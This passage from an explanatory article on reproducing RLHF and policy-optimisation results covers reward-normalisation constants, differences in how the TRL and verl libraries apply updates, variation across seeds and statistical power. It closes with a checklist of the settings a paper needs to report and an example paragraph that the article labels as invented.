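It also matters where the constant is added. OpenAI's whitening function adds $10^{-8}$ to the *variance*, which sets a minimum divisor of $10^{-4}$, a hundred times Wang's. If the rewards had a standard deviation of $10^{-5}$, whitening would scale it to about 0.1, whereas Wang's formula would scale it to about 0.9.

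### One batch, one update or several

TRL and verl can also differ in how they use the same batch. In *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*, Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues (2026) propose replacing PPO's limit on probability ratios with a smooth penalty. They compared it with GRPO using rewards for checkable mathematics answers, training 48 models with TRL and 32 with verl.

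One study found that verl can split a batch into minibatches and update the policy after each one, whereas TRL could only reuse the whole batch. Suppose a paper specifies 512 responses per batch and one pass through them. TRL then makes a single update, so all the probability ratios are 1 and clipping them has no effect. With minibatches of 128, verl makes four updates, and from the second onwards clipping can remove tokens from the update.

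The number of updates per batch can affect whether training is stable. When Çağatan and colleagues reused each batch 8 times in TRL, GRPO became unstable, and with 16 passes it collapsed in most configurations. The difference between the libraries also depends on the version. Hugging Face's June 2026 documentation lists a setting, `steps_per_generation`, that can spread one set of responses over several updates.

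Çağatan and colleagues used OpenRLHF's default settings for their experiments with a learned reward model, with two responses per prompt. They compared runs at the default KL coefficient with runs at zero. For RLOO, removing the KL penalty raised the length-adjusted AlpacaEval score from 7.25 to 8.15. To interpret that difference, a reader needs to know the default coefficient in their version of OpenRLHF and whether the reward was normalised.

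### Are these differences larger than chance?

Researchers faced this problem before RLHF. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2018), Henderson and colleagues ran the same algorithm ten times with the same settings, split the runs into two groups of five, and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms. In *Implementation Matters in Deep RL* (2020), Engstrom and colleagues found that details of the code, including reward scaling, accounted for most of PPO's advantage over an older method.

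*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compares eight language-model training methods on school mathematics problems, using about 240 runs. It doesn't vary normalisation or use a learned reward model, but it shows how much results can change for other reasons. At 1.5 billion parameters, the standard deviation across three seeds ranged from 0.2 to 1.8 percentage points, depending on the method. At 3 billion parameters, two runs of DPO scored 16.5% and 12.4%.

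Even a paper that reports several seeds may not have measured the variation between them. Li first found that DPO scored exactly 51.18% with three different seeds. The code had not passed the seed to the component that shuffles the training data, so all three runs were identical. After Li corrected this, DPO averaged 49.1%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. The earlier figure was therefore about 2 points too high, although the matching scores had made it look consistent.

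Three seeds also give only a rough estimate of the variation. In another of Li's experiments, DPO at the same size had a standard deviation of 2.3 points over five seeds. If results are normally distributed, a standard deviation of 0.6 from three runs is compatible with a true value between about 0.3 and 3.8.

Detecting a small effect takes many runs. The next table shows roughly how many runs per method it takes to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 1 point at the usual 5% significance level.

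| Standard deviation across seeds | Runs per method |
|---|---|
| 0.6 points | 6 |
| 1 point | 16 |
| 2 points | 63 |

One DPO variant averaged 4.1 points more than DPO, but the difference was not statistically significant after Li corrected for the number of comparisons. This contradicts Li's claim that five seeds were enough to detect differences of 1 point or more with 80% power.

Model size can change the results even more. Among five methods that learn from fixed data, SimPO, which trains on preference pairs without a reference model, ranked last at 1.5 billion parameters, with 38.7%, and first at 7 billion, with 85.8%. At 7 billion, its 2-point lead over DPO is no larger than the variation between seeds that Li found at 3 billion, but its 9-point lead over supervised fine-tuning is harder to attribute to chance. The 7-billion-parameter runs also trained only a small set of added weights,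 though Li found that this made little difference at 3 billion.

A missing detail makes a failed reproduction hard to interpret. If the new result is 1 point lower, the seed could explain it, and so could a different normalisation divisor. Running the original code with more seeds would help to separate the two, but only if the original version can still be identified and run. The effect of a detail can also depend on model size. The difference between the two Adam optimisers hardly mattered on the smallest GPT-2 model but became serious on the largest.

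### What a paper needs to state

A reader can rebuild the reward signal from eight pieces of information. Each has caused a documented problem when missing or unclear.

| Information | Problem when it is missing or unclear |
|---|---|
| Order of operations | Adding rewards before or after normalising them can change which response becomes more likely |
| What counts as a sample, and which samples supply the statistics | Wang's groups of four contained up to 200 samples, and Llama 2's source for its statistics is unknown |
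| Full formula, including the small constant | In Hou's paper, "normalized by the group mean" involves both subtraction and division |
| Place of the KL penalty | Tamber and colleagues' reward normalisation affects the policy only if the penalty is part of the reward |
| Fixed scores and deductions | Huang and colleagues had to guess the score of unfinished summaries |
| Mean and spread of the raw scores | The same KL coefficient was about 40% stronger for one of Huang and colleagues' reward models than for another |
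| Code version and configuration | TRL's default KL coefficient changed from 0.04 to 0 |
| Seeds, and what they control | Li's three seeds produced identical runs |

All of this fits into one paragraph. The settings and results in the following example are invented.

> The reward model scores each response at its end-of-text token. The code subtracts 4.8 from the score and divides by 1.9, the fixed mean and population standard deviation of the raw scores of 10,000 responses, one from the starting policy for each training prompt. A response that reaches 512 tokens without ending receives a normalised score of −3. The code then subtracts 0.05 times the sum over response tokens of log π − log π_ref, where π_ref is the starting policy. It does not whiten token rewards. For each prompt, the policy writes four responses, and the baseline for each is the mean reward of the other three. The code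 divides the resulting advantages by s + 10⁻⁶, where s is their population standard deviation over the 512 responses in the batch. Every token in a response has the same advantage. The loss is the sum over tokens divided by the number of response tokens in the batch, and each batch produces one update. During the last 100 updates, raw scores had a mean of 6.7 and a standard deviation of 1.2, and 0.4% of responses did not end. Three policies, trained with seeds 1, 2 and 3, share one reward model. The seed controls prompt order and sampling, and all three runs produced different responses from the first batch onwards. The code uses TRL 1.12.0, and the supplement contains the full configuration, the changes to the trainer and the command that starts the reward model server.

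With this information, a reader can convert the settings for a different reward model. A KL coefficient of 0.05 on the normalised scale is 0.095 on the raw scale. The score of −3 for an unfinished response is a raw score of −0.9. That is three standard deviations below the average when training begins and more than six below it at the end.
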